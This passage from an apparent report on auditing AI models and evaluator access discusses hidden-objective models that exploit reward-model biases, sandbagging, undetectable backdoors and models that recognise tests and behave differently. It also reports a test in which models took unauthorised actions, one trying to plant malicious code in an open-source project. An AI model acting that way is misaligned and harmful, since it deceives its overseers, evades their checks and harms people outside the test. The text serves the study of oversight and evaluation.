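The ambiguity remains even if constant rewards are excluded. Against the three-row agent in the prisoner's dilemma, always cooperating is best for a player who wants points for itself, one who wants the highest total for both players, and one who likes to cooperate. The first two would act differently only against a different partner. If the agent cooperated 90% of the time even after a defection, the selfish player would switch to defecting. The player who cares about the total would keep cooperating, because the two players would then earn a combined 5.9 points per round, compared with 4.7 if it defected.

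Auditors can look for situations that separate possible goals in this way. When Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the hidden-objective model, they rewarded it for exploiting some biases but left out five others, which it had only read about. The model exploited those five too, which suggests that it had learned a general aim rather than a list of habits. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring responses did not generalise to the five. Such tests rule out some possible goals, but many will still fit.

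The weights may contain evidence about goals that behaviour doesn't reveal, such as a feature that tracks what a reward model would prefer. But a model need not represent its goal separately from its habits, and finding such a feature does not show how much it influences the model's actions. In practice, access to the weights has not been enough to settle what a model's goals are, even when researchers planted its flaws themselves. Querying is also limited. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some networks can be altered in ways that no efficient querying can detect.

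### What outside evaluators receive

Outside evaluators have usually had less access than the winning teams in the hidden-objective game. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that evaluators could often query a model, and sometimes read its written reasoning, but could not examine its activations or weights. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also had little time with Claude Sonnet 4.5, less than a week each. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that even this access depends on the developer's discretion.

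The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, but says that most evaluations should have at least 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels of access, from queries with minimal background information to full access to activations and gradients with detailed information about training.

Companies began to offer evaluators more access in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. METR will publish its results. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded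 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the arrangements, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms of the others.

| Organisation | What it will examine at OpenAI | Announced access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems |
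| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from versions of the model, records of its training and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor and debug them | Analysis of the model's internals |

Goodfire is the only one whose task centres on the model's internals. The others will rely mainly on records of training, testing and use inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls access to materials such as training data and internal test results "outside-the-box". This access may be at least as valuable as access to the weights, judging by how much searching the training data helped in the hidden-objective game.

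OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice of evaluators, but also thinks the pilot falls short of the promise.

A developer can also reduce an outside auditor's access. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic did not give the UK institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. In an earlier test by the institute, models took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and one tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged failures in security controls and model behaviour, and paused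 some external cybersecurity tests.

### The case for more access, and the objections

Casper, Kolt and colleagues argue against relying on queries because evaluators cannot try every input, and because query methods have been unreliable at finding hidden triggers and ways around a model's safeguards. An evaluator with internal access can use gradients to search for harmful inputs, alter activations directly, or train the model further to bring out abilities it does not normally show.

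The sandbagging game supports the argument for further training, since training on one demonstration did what 160 person-hours of other methods could not. AuditBench gives much weaker support for today's interpretability tools. Its results suggest that an auditor with the weights and little time could do worse than one with a good set of queries. This is no reason to withhold the weights, because an auditor who has them can still use every query method and ignore a misleading tool.

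Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model come too late, because some serious incidents happen earlier in development. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently afterwards, like the programs that could tell test inputs from the real game. Much of the risk depends on whether the company's own monitoring works, which an evaluator could not learn from a copy of the weights. For similar reasons, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

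The main objection to wider access is security. Even the probabilities of a model's outputs can reveal details of its architecture, and access to activations and gradients makes the model easier to reconstruct. Evaluators may also learn how to get past a model's safeguards, and that knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. Evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time and can delay a release.

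Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks. An evaluator can run many analyses of the model's internals through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work on site under supervision with a temporary account. The evaluator can also supply examples for further training and query the resulting model without holding its weights. More private techniques, which would let evaluators run computations on data they cannot see, are still too slow and cumbersome for routine use on large models.

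Confidentiality is harder to reconcile with an audit's purpose, because the public has to trust conclusions without necessarily seeing the evidence. Anthropic says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and that evaluators can examine it and publish their reasoning rather than the information itself. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.
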